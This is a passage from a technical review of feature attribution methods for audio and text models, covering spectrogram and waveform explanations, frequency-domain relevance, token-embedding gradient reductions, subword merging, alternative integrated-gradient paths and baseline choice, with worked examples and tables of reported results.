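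Going the other way, to get spectrogram scores for a model that takes waveforms, is harder because the user has to turn the spectrogram back into a waveform and feed that to the model. Shen and colleagues do this for wav2vec2 by putting an inverse short-time Fourier transform in front of it. They move the frame by 320 samples at a time so that each column of scores matches one of the model's 20-millisecond steps. The inverse needs the phase, so it does not work on magnitudes or mel bands alone.

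Two of the steps can spoil the calculation. The first is the logarithm, which can cause errors if IG starts from a silent waveform. The waveform along IG's path is αx, so the energy in each band grows as α². Software adds a small constant to this energy to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If a band's full energy is a million times that constant, its log energy rises as log(1 + 10⁶α²), and about half of the total rise occurs before α = 0.03. Only one of 20 evenly spaced points falls in that range. The completeness check should reveal the resulting error, and more points near the start would reduce it.

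Normalisation causes a worse problem. Frommholz and colleagues divide each clip by its own root mean square, a measure of loudness, so doubling the volume leaves the model's score unchanged. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the gradient-times-input attributions for the raw samples then sum to zero, however confident the model is. IG from silence also fails, because the model's score is constant along the path except for a jump at silence itself. The simple solution is to compute attributions for the normalised waveform.

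Subtracting an average also changes what zero means. Gradient times input and most LRP rules multiply by the input value, so an input of 0 always gets a score of 0. In a raw waveform, a run of zeros is silence, but in a spectrogram with the training average subtracted, 0 is the average sound level. A cell in the attribution map may therefore be blank because the recording was at that average, even if the model depends on that cell.

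### Learned front ends

Models such as wav2vec2 replace most of this chain with convolutional layers that learn their own filters from data and produce vectors of 512 numbers. Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, fed the layers artificial sounds made of sine waves and found that the vectors retain information about pitch, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels), amplitude and timing. This is much the same information as in a spectrogram, except that the distance between two vectors also reflects how similar the sounds are.

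*Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023) cites earlier work in which the learned features correlated highly with mel spectrograms. *Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor* (2025) found that deeper convolutional layers were better for distinguishing front vowels from back vowels, and concluded that the layers do more than replicate MFCCs. These findings are compatible because features can correlate with a spectrogram and still organize the same information more usefully.

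None of this explains what any one of the 512 numbers represents. Users therefore usually add up the scores in each vector, which shows when something mattered but not whether it was pitch, loudness or a formant. They can also use gradients to extend the scores back to the waveform, but its samples are no easier to interpret. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that most explanation methods for audio still score inputs or features and do not explain what hidden neurons represent.

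### One tone, three different maps

A very small example shows why scores for single samples are so hard to read. The function

f(x) = (x₀ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)²

takes four samples and measures the strength of one frequency, a wave that completes one cycle in four samples. A constant signal such as (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, and so does the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1). The tone x = (0, 1, 0, −1) scores 4.

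With a zero baseline, the gradient of this function grows in proportion to α along IG's path, so its average is half the gradient at x. The gradient at x is (0, 4, 0, −4). Halving it and multiplying by x gives IG scores of (0, 2, 0, 2).

If the same tone starts one sample earlier, the input is (1, 0, −1, 0) and the scores are (2, 0, 2, 0). If it starts half a sample earlier, the input is about (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71) and the scores are (1, 1, 1, 1). All three maps correctly add up to 4. But the original map and the one for the one-sample shift have no highlighted sample in common, even though a listener could not tell the two tones apart and f has the same value for both.

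The discrete Fourier transform of the four samples is

yₖ = ½ · Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/4)

For k = 1 this is ½[(x₀ − x₂) − i(x₁ − x₃)], so f(x) = 4|y₁|². The function depends only on the magnitude at one frequency, and shifting the tone changes only the phase. The frequency-domain scores are therefore 2 at k = 1 and 2 at k = 3 for all three inputs. For real signals, k = 3 mirrors k = 1 and represents the same frequency, so all the relevance stays at that frequency.

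### Virtual inspection layers

Vielhaben and colleagues worked out how to get such frequency scores from a model trained on waveforms, without retraining it. They place a transform T and its inverse in front of the model:

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

The transform T and its inverse T⁻¹ cancel out, so the model's output stays the same. But the network now has an extra layer, the virtual inspection layer, whose values are the recording's frequency components. LRP passes relevance back to the samples as usual, then through T⁻¹ to the frequency components.

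For the Fourier transform, the rule for this last step follows from the way the inverse builds each sample out of waves. If frequency k has magnitude rₖ and phase φₖ, then

xₙ = Σₖ (rₖ/√N) · cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)

LRP's proportional rule gives each frequency the same share of a sample's relevance as it has of the sample's value. Adding up these shares over all N samples gives

Rₖ = (rₖ/√N) · Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) · Rₙ/xₙ

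Vielhaben and colleagues call this DFT-LRP. It conserves relevance because the cosine terms, summed over all k, equal xₙ, which cancels the xₙ in the denominator and leaves the sum of the Rₙ. The formula in their paper has −φₖ and no factor of 1/√N. These must be slips, because the formula as printed would give −4 instead of 2 at each of the two positions for the four-sample tone.

The formula divides by xₙ, which is exactly zero for many samples in a padded recording. Vielhaben and colleagues define 0/0 as 0 and in practice add a small constant to the denominator. This preserves the total but can put relevance in the wrong place. For example, let f(x) = x₀ + x₁ with the input (1, 0). The function depends only on the average level, so k = 0 should get the whole score of 1, but the formula with 0/0 = 0 gives ½ to k = 0 and ½ to k = 1. Applying gradient times input or IG directly to the extended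 model avoids the division and gives the right answer.

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) extended IG to any differentiable transform with a differentiable inverse, including those that produce complex numbers. Their method treats the real and imaginary parts as separate inputs and adds their scores, which preserves completeness. They showed that, for the Fourier transform, this method is equivalent to IG with a virtual inspection layer. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) takes a similar approach with wavelets, which are short waves of different lengths.

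Magnitude and mel spectrograms have no exact inverse, so these guarantees do not apply to them. Kechris and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen transform can produce clean-looking but misleading maps. The four-sample tone gives a concentrated frequency map because f measures a frequency. A model that detects a single click would give a map that is concentrated over time but spread out over frequency.

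### The cost of cutting sound into frames

Speech changes over time, so users normally want scores by both time and frequency. The short-time version of DFT-LRP conserves total relevance for any choice of frames, but it conserves relevance within each frame only if the frames do not overlap. In practice, non-overlapping frames need sharp edges, because frames that fade in and out would lose the sound at their edges. Sharp edges cause spectral leakage, which spreads the energy of a pure tone, and some of the relevance, to other frequencies.

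Vielhaben and colleagues measured the effect on artificial signals of 2,560 samples, each a sum of sine waves with a little noise. They trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present, and it was right 99.9% of the time. They then calculated how much of the positive relevance fell on the frequencies the network had to detect.

| Length of frame | LRP, IG, gradient × input | Gradient alone |
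|---|---|---|
| Whole signal | 94% | 51% |
| One half | 80% | 51% |
| One quarter | 67% | 51% |
| One tenth | 36% | 51% |

The network was the same in every row, so the fall from 94% to 36% comes entirely from how the signal was cut into frames. Short frames cannot separate nearby frequencies. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the network relied on the wrong frequencies.

With much stronger noise in training, the share of relevance for the whole signal dropped from 94% to 80%. The gap disappeared when Vielhaben and colleagues counted only the range of frequencies in which the tones could occur, so the missing relevance was on noise at higher frequencies.

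In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) found a larger problem on the same kind of data. For a network trained with little noise, 99.1% of the frequencies that IG and LRP scored highest were the right ones. For a network trained with strong noise, this fell to 52.4% for IG and 63.8% for LRP. Their own method, also called FreqRISE, got 100% right for both networks. It removes a random half of the frequencies, converts the rest back to a waveform and runs the model, and it repeats this 3,000 times for each signal. A frequency's score is the model's average output over the runs that kept it.

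Both networks classified every test signal correctly, so a user could not have told from their accuracy that IG had become so much worse. FreqRISE's maps look cluttered because random sampling gives every frequency some score, so Brüsch and colleagues set the lowest 99.7% of scores to zero. This leaves about four of the 1,281 frequencies, which is also the largest possible number of correct frequencies, so the threshold would be harder to choose for a real recording.

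### Spoken digits

*Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of attribution for speech. The researchers recorded 60 people, 12 women and 48 men, saying each digit from zero to nine 50 times in quiet offices. Their dataset, AudioMNIST, has 30,000 recordings and has since become a standard test for audio explanations.

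They reduced the recordings from 48,000 to 8,000 samples a second, which removed everything above 4,000 Hz, including much of the energy in an "s" sound. They then trained two kinds of network, one on spectrograms and one on waveforms, to recognise the digit or the speaker's gender. The test speakers did not appear in the training data.

| Accuracy | Digit | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network | 95.8% | 95.9% |
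| Waveform network | 92.5% | 91.7% |

LRP maps for the same spectrogram differed between the gender and digit tasks, which is a minimum requirement for a useful method. For gender, most of the relevance lay at low frequencies, suggesting that the network used the pitch of the voice and its first overtones. For digits, the maps showed distinct patterns, but Becker and colleagues could not easily connect them to phonemes.

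To test the idea about pitch, they scaled the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by 1.5 and the women's by 0.66, so that the pitch and the spacing of the overtones roughly matched those of the other gender. The network then assigned about 80% of the speakers to the opposite gender, and its accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

This is much stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone, but it does not isolate pitch. Stretching the whole frequency axis also moves the formants, which differ between men and women too. A better test would change the pitch without moving the formants.

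The waveform maps were harder to use. Relevance seemed to fall mainly on samples with large amplitudes, and the zeros added as padding got none. This form of LRP gives every zero in the input a score of zero, so the padding's scores are not evidence that the network ignored it.

Becker and colleagues tested the waveform scores by setting a small share of the samples to zero, chosen at random, by loudness or by LRP score. Zeroing 1% of the samples reduced accuracy on digits from 92.5% to 92% for random samples, 85% for the loudest and 77% for those with the highest LRP scores.

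LRP's lead over random deletion is 15 points, but choosing the loudest samples accounts for 7 of them. The remaining 8 points suggest that LRP found something about the network beyond the volume of the recording. The gender network barely reacted to random deletion until 60% of the signal was gone. Becker and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely on the outline of the waveform, which remains when the deleted samples are scattered evenly. They left this question for later work, and it is hard to settle from a list of 8,000 scores.

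Vielhaben and colleagues later planted a shortcut in the same dataset to see which kind of map would reveal it. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the recordings of "zero" and trained a waveform network on the result. The network reached about 94% accuracy, but it labelled 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit.

The frequency map for a noisy "zero" concentrated relevance below 50 Hz, where speech has little energy. The time map differed visibly from a normal network's only in showing some relevance before and after the spoken word. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that only the frequency map makes the shortcut clear. An alert user might still have asked why silence mattered, but the time map would not have shown them what to remove.

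Brüsch and colleagues compared methods on AudioMNIST by deleting the top-scoring 5% to 50% of features in steps. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's probability for the true class, so lower numbers mean the deletions reduced that probability more. For waveforms, FreqRISE reduces to an older method, RISE, which hides stretches of time.

| | Digit: time | Digit: frequency | Digit: both | Gender: time | Gender: frequency | Gender: both |
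|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

No method is best in every case. Hiding parts of the input works poorly over time alone but very well over time and frequency together for digits, which makes sense because a spoken digit is a sequence of sounds with different frequencies. The test may favour FreqRISE, which also computes its scores by deletion. FreqRISE could also use smooth, overlapping frames, while Brüsch and colleagues restricted IG and LRP to sharp-edged frames to conserve relevance.

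Scores from different domains are not directly comparable, because deleting 5% of the frequencies damages a recording differently from deleting 5% of the samples. Vielhaben and colleagues give the same warning about their own deletion tests. The warning also applies to the finding by Kechris and colleagues that the best domain depends on the task. Their lowest score for digits, 0.097, came from the complex cepstrum (a Fourier transform of the logarithm of the spectrum), but it was practically the same as the 0.099 for time and frequency together.

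### Do waveform and spectrogram models use different evidence?

After converting a waveform model's attribution scores to the frequency domain, a user can compare them with those of a model trained on frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to classify speakers' sex, one on waveforms and one on the magnitudes of each recording's frequencies. The waveform network was right 92% of the time and the frequency network 98%.

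The average correlation between the two networks' frequency scores was only 0.43. For men's voices, the waveform network relied on the pitch, at 99–156 Hz, and on two groups of overtones, while the frequency network relied mostly on the pitch alone. For women's voices, the frequency network also had high scores at 18–20 Hz, which is far below any voice and must be noise. So this network, the more accurate of the two, may have been using a flaw in the recordings.

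Frommholz and colleagues made a similar comparison on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of ten city noises such as drilling, sirens and barking. One network took waveforms and the other, YAMNet, took log-mel spectrograms. Their test accuracies were almost the same, at 54.9% and 53.5%. They converted the waveform network's relevance scores to YAMNet's 64 mel bands and found the most relevant band for each class in each network. These bands were close for children playing, at 528 and 482 Hz, but farther apart for drilling, at 1,414 and 528 Hz, and for car horns, at 791 and 201 Hz.

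YAMNet's maps looked much the same for every class. The average similarity was 0.593 between two maps from the same class and 0.584 between two from different classes. The waveform network's maps differed more by class. Frommholz and colleagues then altered the sounds in ways that would not confuse a human listener.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Waveform network | YAMNet |
|---|---|---|
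| Removing low frequencies | −4.4 | −18.2 |
| Removing high frequencies | −3.9 | −8.5 |
| Shifting the pitch of sirens by seven semitones | −9.7 | −25.0 |

They conclude that the network trained on spectrograms relies more on pitch. The results support this for YAMNet but do not show that spectrograms are the cause, because the two networks also have very different designs and sizes. YAMNet has about 32 million parameters, and the waveform network has 2.5 million.

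*Interpreting Deep Urban Sound Classification in Driving Environment Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Colussi and Ntalampiras, 2021) trained the same network design on mel spectrograms and on constant-Q spectrograms, whose frequencies are spaced in equal ratios like the notes of a piano. Accuracy was over 95% with mel spectrograms and close to 90% with constant-Q, and sirens and car horns produced narrow bands of relevance. However, the paper used LRP's "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs regardless of the weights or the recording. Maps made this way are weak evidence of what either network learned, even where they agree with human hearing.

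None of these comparisons controls for random seed. Two networks trained on the same waveforms from different seeds may also rely on different evidence, and their maps might correlate no better than 0.43. Without measuring that correlation, the comparisons cannot separate the effect of the input representation from random variation in training.

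## What changes when words enter a model as vectors?

A word cannot change slightly, so gradient methods for text compute gradients with respect to token embeddings. In the standard version of the language model BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers, so a gradient method returns 768 scores per token. Users reduce these to one score per token, and the way they do so can determine which word scores highest. Perturbation methods avoid this step because they hide whole tokens.

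### From hundreds of scores to one

The two main reductions are the dot product of the gradient g with the embedding e, and the length of the gradient:

g · e = Σⱼ gⱼeⱼ and ‖g‖ = √(Σⱼ gⱼ²)

Suppose a token's gradient is (3, −3) and its embedding is (1, 1). Their dot product is 3 − 3 = 0, but the gradient's length is √18, or about 4.24, so the token is irrelevant by the first measure and quite important by the second.

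The length of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the score could change as the embedding moves, which here happens towards (1, −1). There may be no word in that direction. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the score would change between an embedding of zeros and the actual one, if the model were linear. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) call the length sensitivity and reserve the word saliency for the dot product. A model can be very sensitive at some position even though the word there contributed nothing.

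The dot product has a second justification. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) treats each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 for the word present and 0 for all others. Multiplying each entry by its gradient leaves a single non-zero number, so the token has one score without any need to combine entries. By the chain rule, that number is g · e.

The dot product of a word's vector and its gradient can be negative, unlike the gradient's length. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives the example "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", after which a model predicts "are". The plural "companies" supports this prediction, while the singular "U.S." and "Europe" support "is" and should get negative scores. The gradient's length would be positive for all three. It can also be greatest for words with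 no obvious connection to the output. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) examines a negative film review in which the words with the longest gradients were neutral.

Another weakness of gradient length is that it depends on how the model stores its embeddings. If we multiply the first number of every embedding by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10, the model's outputs stay the same. But a token's gradient of (3, −3) becomes (0.3, −3), and its length falls from 4.24 to 3.01. A token with the gradient (0, 4) keeps its length of 4 and now ranks higher. The dot products of gradients and embeddings do not change.

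For IG, the natural choice is to add up each token's scores across all embedding dimensions, because this preserves completeness. Some users then rescale these sums. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides each token's score by the sum of the absolute scores, on the grounds that the size of IG scores depends on the scale of the embeddings. This keeps the signs and the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

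These arguments favour the dot product, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Ding and Koehn tested both reductions on 1,448 sentence openings from news text, checking whether the highest-scoring noun matched the predicted verb in number. They used plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the input. For a transformer with SmoothGrad, the dot product passed 84.2% of the tests and the length 59.2%. With plain gradients, the length did slightly better than the dot product, at 60.4% against 55.1%. The test puts the length at a disadvantage because passing it requires distinguishing words that support a prediction from words that oppose it.

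Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached the opposite result. They multiplied gradients by embeddings and took either the average or the length of the resulting vector. They tested three kinds of network on three tasks and combined five measures, including agreement with human annotators and the effect of masking the top words. The length scored higher in all nine cases. For a transformer that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, the length scored 0.796 and the average scored 0.364.

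The problem with averaging may be that positive and negative values cancel. This is more likely than the explanation Atanasova and colleagues suspect, that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between them. The average is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions, which is the same for every token, so the average and the dot product rank tokens identically. For plain gradients, the average and the length scored within 0.09 of each other in every case. This may be because Captum, a widely used attribution library, returns absolute values for plain gradients by default, and absolute values cannot cancel.

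The best reduction also seems to depend on the model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in training data and found that gradient length located them best in BERT, while the dot product usually did better than length in the LSTM, an older network. They also show a film review in which "eastwood" scores highest by gradient length and lowest by gradient times input, so a developer checking whether the model relied on actors' names could get either answer.

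### Words in pieces

Many words have no embedding of their own because a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps common words whole and breaks up rarer ones. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "sp" and "ending". The model then has two vectors for one word, and an attribution method divides the word's score between them.

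Splitting a word into pieces can be informative. *DePass* (2025), which introduces a method of tracing the output back through a transformer, notes that scores may be spread over the pieces of a name. It suggests that a high score on one piece can show what triggered the model's memory of the whole name. But most readers want a score for the whole word, so software merges the pieces. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for models that generate text, calls this merging a fundamental but often overlooked step.

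There is no standard rule for it. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, add up the scores of the pieces, for example the three pieces of "unmotivated". *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the highest score among the pieces. The choice can easily change a ranking:

| | Scores of the pieces | Sum | Maximum | Average |
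|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in three pieces | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Word in one piece | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word in two pieces | 0.7, −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Each rule puts a different word first. As with frames of speech, a sum tends to favour words with many parts, while a maximum ignores pieces that count against the prediction. It is unclear how often the choice of rule matters on real text. A study could measure this with little effort by applying all three rules to the same scores and counting how often the top word changes.

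Adding up occlusion scores is as risky for pieces of a word as for frames of a vowel, but with pieces of a word the total can be too high. Suppose "unmotivated" is split into three pieces, and hiding any one of them makes the word unrecognisable and lowers the model's score by 0.6. The three occlusion scores add up to 1.8, even though hiding the whole word also lowers the model's score by 0.6. Captum lets users define words, phrases or sentences as the units to hide. This is partly to keep the pieces of a word together, and partly because hiding "Palm" in the name of a Florida city leaves a name that no city has.

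Merging the pieces afterwards also doesn't undo how the split affected the model. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that SHAP's rules for merging pieces do not always match how the model processes the text, so some scores stay attached to fragments. *The Query Channel* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that very fine tokenisation may make faithful scores harder to recover by hiding tokens, because there are more units to tell apart.

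The most direct evidence on how words are split is about accuracy. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) compared splits that keep negative affixes such as "un-" whole with splits that do not. Models were somewhat better at recognising negation when the affix was intact, but the difference was not significant. IG scores on selected examples suggested that the models combined information from the pieces even after a bad split. However, the study found no clear pattern in the scores for the negation task, and it did not measure whether a different split changes which word ranks first.

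### The space between two words

The points on IG's path from a black baseline to an image are darker versions of that image. A text model's vocabulary, however, is perhaps 30,000 separate points in a 768-dimensional space, and a straight line from the baseline to the embedding of "good" will normally pass through no other token's embedding. The gradients along this line therefore describe the model's behaviour on inputs it never receives in training or use.

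Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. The path starts at the embedding w of the word and moves towards the baseline w′ in m steps:

1. Find the words whose embeddings are nearest to w, and pick one of them as the anchor. The "greedy" version picks the word that step 2 would move least. The "max-count" version picks the word with the most dimensions already between w and w′.
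2. Keep every dimension of the anchor that lies between w and w′. Replace every other dimension with a value one mth of the way from w to w′. The result is the next point on the path.
3. Treat the anchor as the new w and repeat.

For example, let w = (4, 2), w′ = (0, 0) and m = 4, and let the anchor be (3, 5). The 3 lies between 4 and 0, so it stays. The 5 does not lie between 2 and 0, so it becomes 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The next point is (3, 1.5), which is still not a word. The attribution for dimension j adds up the gradients along the path, each multiplied by the length of its step:

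DIGⱼ = Σₖ ∂f(xᵏ)/∂xⱼ · (xⱼᵏ⁺¹ − xⱼᵏ)

Sanyal and Ren tested Discretized IG on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews in three datasets: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Their main measure, log-odds, is the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class after a padding token replaces the top-scoring 20% of words. A more negative value means these words mattered more to the prediction. By this measure, the better version of Discretized IG beat IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On SST2 with DistilBERT, IG scored −0.950 and Discretized IG scored −1.259.

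The path did come closer to real words, but it is doubtful that this caused the improvement. The correlation between closeness and log-odds averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across combinations, with just three methods compared in each. When Sanyal and Ren picked the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-odds on IMDB with DistilBERT was −0.834, compared with −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the full method, so random anchors achieved most of the gain.

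Discretized IG is also harder to check. Using more points makes IG's scores add up more accurately, but in Discretized IG more steps produce a longer path, and the error rose from 2.3% with 10 steps to 11% with 300. Sanyal and Ren reduce the error by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points on the path, but these midpoints are again not words.

### One word at a time

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, sees a different problem with the straight path. IG moves every word at once, so halfway along, "the film was not good" consists of five half-erased words, and the model may treat them as a sentence with another meaning. Sequential IG keeps all words fixed except one. For word i, the baseline x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the original sentence with that word replaced by the mask token, which BERT and similar models learn to fill in during training:

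SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x⁽ⁱ⁾ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

The word's score is the sum over its vector's dimensions j, and a last step rescales the scores of the whole sentence. The scores do not add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for a fully masked one.

Enguehard notes that completeness holds for each word separately in Sequential IG, which means that the sum for word i equals f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾). This is the word's occlusion score with the mask token as the replacement. Apart from numerical error and rescaling, Sequential IG therefore uses many gradients to compute what occlusion gets from one extra run of the model per word. It also shares occlusion's weakness with redundant evidence, and would give both "refund" and "broken" a score of 0 in the complaint example. Enguehard compared Sequential IG with five other methods, but not with occlusion.

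The comparison used the same models, datasets and measures as Sanyal and Ren. With the mask token as the baseline, Sequential IG had better log-odds than IG in eight of nine cases, including −1.19 against −0.981 on SST2 with BERT. Sequential IG's running time grows with the number of words, and explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on one graphics processor. Using 10 points per word instead of 50 makes it faster. On SST2, where a sentence has about 25 words, it then took about as long as IG with 250 points and still had better log-odds, −1.14 against −0.999. Occlusion would need about 26 runs of the model for a sentence of that length, and no gradients.

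Enguehard found that when all methods used the mask token as the baseline, plain IG had better log-odds than Discretized IG in all nine cases. Enguehard concludes that this undermines the idea that gaps between words are an important problem for attribution. Enguehard also disputes the rule that every dimension must move steadily from the word to the baseline, since completeness holds even on paths that double back.

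*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) tries to fix a problem with the path in Discretized IG. Each anchor depends on the previous one, so the path can end up far from both the word and the baseline. The new method first marks evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two. For each point, it chooses an anchor from nearby words by the greedy or max-count rule, then adjusts the anchor's dimensions as Sanyal and Ren do. The path still bends towards real words but stays close to the line.

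The experiments used BERT and DistilBERT on the three film-review datasets, and BERT on 950 questions from SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Uniform Discretized IG had the best log-odds in all six film-review comparisons. Its gains on SQuAD were small: masking the half of the tokens it ranked highest lowered the model's output for the start of the answer by 0.742, compared with 0.732 for IG.

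The table brings together the log-odds from the three studies for DistilBERT on SST2.

| Study | Baseline | IG | Discretized | Sequential | Uniform Discretized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | padding | −0.950 | −1.259 | – | – |
| Enguehard | padding | −0.954 | −1.222 | −1.993 | – |
| Enguehard | mask | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 | – |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | padding, but mask for Uniform Discretized | −0.950 | −1.229 | – | −1.653 |

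In the last row, the IG result is identical to Sanyal and Ren's with the padding baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu therefore changed both the path and the baseline, so their comparison cannot show which change helped. In Enguehard's experiments, plain IG with the mask baseline reached −1.96. A fair test of the new path would use the same baseline for both methods.

The effect of the baseline is uncertain. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its log-odds should be the same in Enguehard's padding and mask-token rows, but for BERT on SST2 they were −0.454 with padding and −0.263 with the mask token. Enguehard probably also changed the token that replaces words in the test. If so, comparisons within a row are fair, but part of the difference between the rows comes from that change in the test.

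Uniform Discretized IG also falls far short of completeness. Its median error on SST2 with DistilBERT was 25%, better than the 33% that Sinha Roy and Kundu measured for Discretized IG but above the 5% that Sanyal and Ren allow. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average error of 4.9% for Discretized IG on the same model and dataset, so the two teams must have implemented the method or calculated the error differently.

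Aghababaei and colleagues later tested Sequential IG on a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on setting and reaching goals. They used tweets about Covid-19, sentences from film reviews, stories about verbal abuse and very short tweets. Sequential IG did not improve on IG as expected, except on one of two measures for texts of up to about ten tokens. On the short tweets, Sequential IG took 4.7 seconds per text and IG took 0.45. The baseline was embeddings of zeros, and for all but the short tweets, Sequential IG used only 50 points while IG used 300. These settings are unlikely to explain the result, since Enguehard found that Sequential IG changed little with the baseline or with fewer points. Aghababaei and colleagues left out Discretized IG because of the computation it needs and its inconsistent results on RoBERTa.

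For now, there is little reason to prefer any of the three repairs to plain IG with a well-chosen baseline. Occlusion is a simpler way to find out what happens when one word is removed.

### Positions and special tokens

A model's input also contains tokens that are not words. BERT adds a marker at the start of the text and a separator at the end of each part, and padding tokens fill out shorter texts. Aghababaei and colleagues keep all of these tokens the same in the baseline as in the input, so they always get an IG score of 0, even if the model depends on them. If the baseline replaces them too, they receive part of the total, and the words' scores change.

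Punctuation marks are tokens like any other, and they often get high scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that about 10% of the four top-scoring tokens under IG and gradient times input were punctuation marks. It cites an earlier study of question answering in which the share for IG was 40%. Some software hides these tokens, which makes a map look more sensible but removes part of the explanation.

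BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding so that the model can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The gradient is the same for both vectors because the model only receives their sum, but the dot product depends on whether the user multiplies the gradient by the word vector, the position vector or the sum. For example, if the gradient is (3, −3), the word vector is (1, 1) and the position vector is (0, −1), the word gets a score of 0, while the position and the sum each get 3. With IG, the position vectors get no score if the baseline keeps them. If the baseline sets the whole sum to zero, the score combines the effects of the word and its position. Many newer language models encode position inside the attention layers, so they have no position vectors to score.

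### Scores at inner layers

The points above apply to the vectors that enter the first layer. Later layers also have one vector per position, but every attention layer mixes information from different positions, as Bastings and Filippova point out when they argue for attributions to the input. A score for the fifth vector in a later layer is therefore not necessarily a score for the fifth word.

Gradient times input can rank words differently at an inner layer than at the input. Suppose a model takes two words with values x₁ = x₂ = 1, and its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ + 2x₁. If the output is h₂, it equals 3. At the inner layer, gradient times input assigns 0 to position 1 and 3 to position 2. At the input, it assigns 2 to the first word and 1 to the second. Both sets of scores are correct and sum to the output, but only the input scores show that the first word contributed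 more.

BERT classifiers usually compute their output from the final vector of the start marker, so an attribution at that layer gives the whole score to a position that has no word. Similarly, in the speech model wav2vec2, the transformer can mix information from anywhere in the recording into the vector for a 20-millisecond step, so a high score for that vector does not show that the sound at that moment mattered.

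## What should the input be compared with?

An attribution score describes a difference between the input and a baseline, so a different baseline gives a different score. Suppose a model represents each of two tokens by a single number and adds the two numbers, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. For the input (3, 2), IG gives scores of 3 and 2 if the baseline is 0 for each token, but 0.5 and −0.5 if the baseline is 2.5 for each token.

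Both pairs satisfy completeness, since 3 + 2 = 5 − 0 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 − 5. Occlusion and Shapley values give the same numbers as IG here because the model is linear, so switching methods would not show which pair is right. The scores of 3 and 2 explain why the output is 5 instead of 0. The scores of 0.5 and −0.5 compare each token with the average of the two, relative to which the second token lowers the output. A reader can't tell from a heatmap alone which comparison it shows.

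With any fixed baseline, IG also gives a score of 0 to every part of the input that equals the baseline, because it multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example, a baseline of 2 gives the second token a score of 0, even though that token supplies 2 of the output's 5. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, but with a baseline of 0 that reading scores 0. IG with a black baseline also cannot highlight the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph.

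A baseline is meant to represent absence, so a user who chooses black to mean "nothing there" should not want black pixels to receive any attribution. But the same value can represent absence in one place and carry information in another, as silence does in speech. For example, "You got the joke right" and "You got the joke, right?" differ partly in a pause. If silence is the baseline, the audio samples in that pause get scores close to 0, however much the model relies on them.

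### Standing in for a missing word

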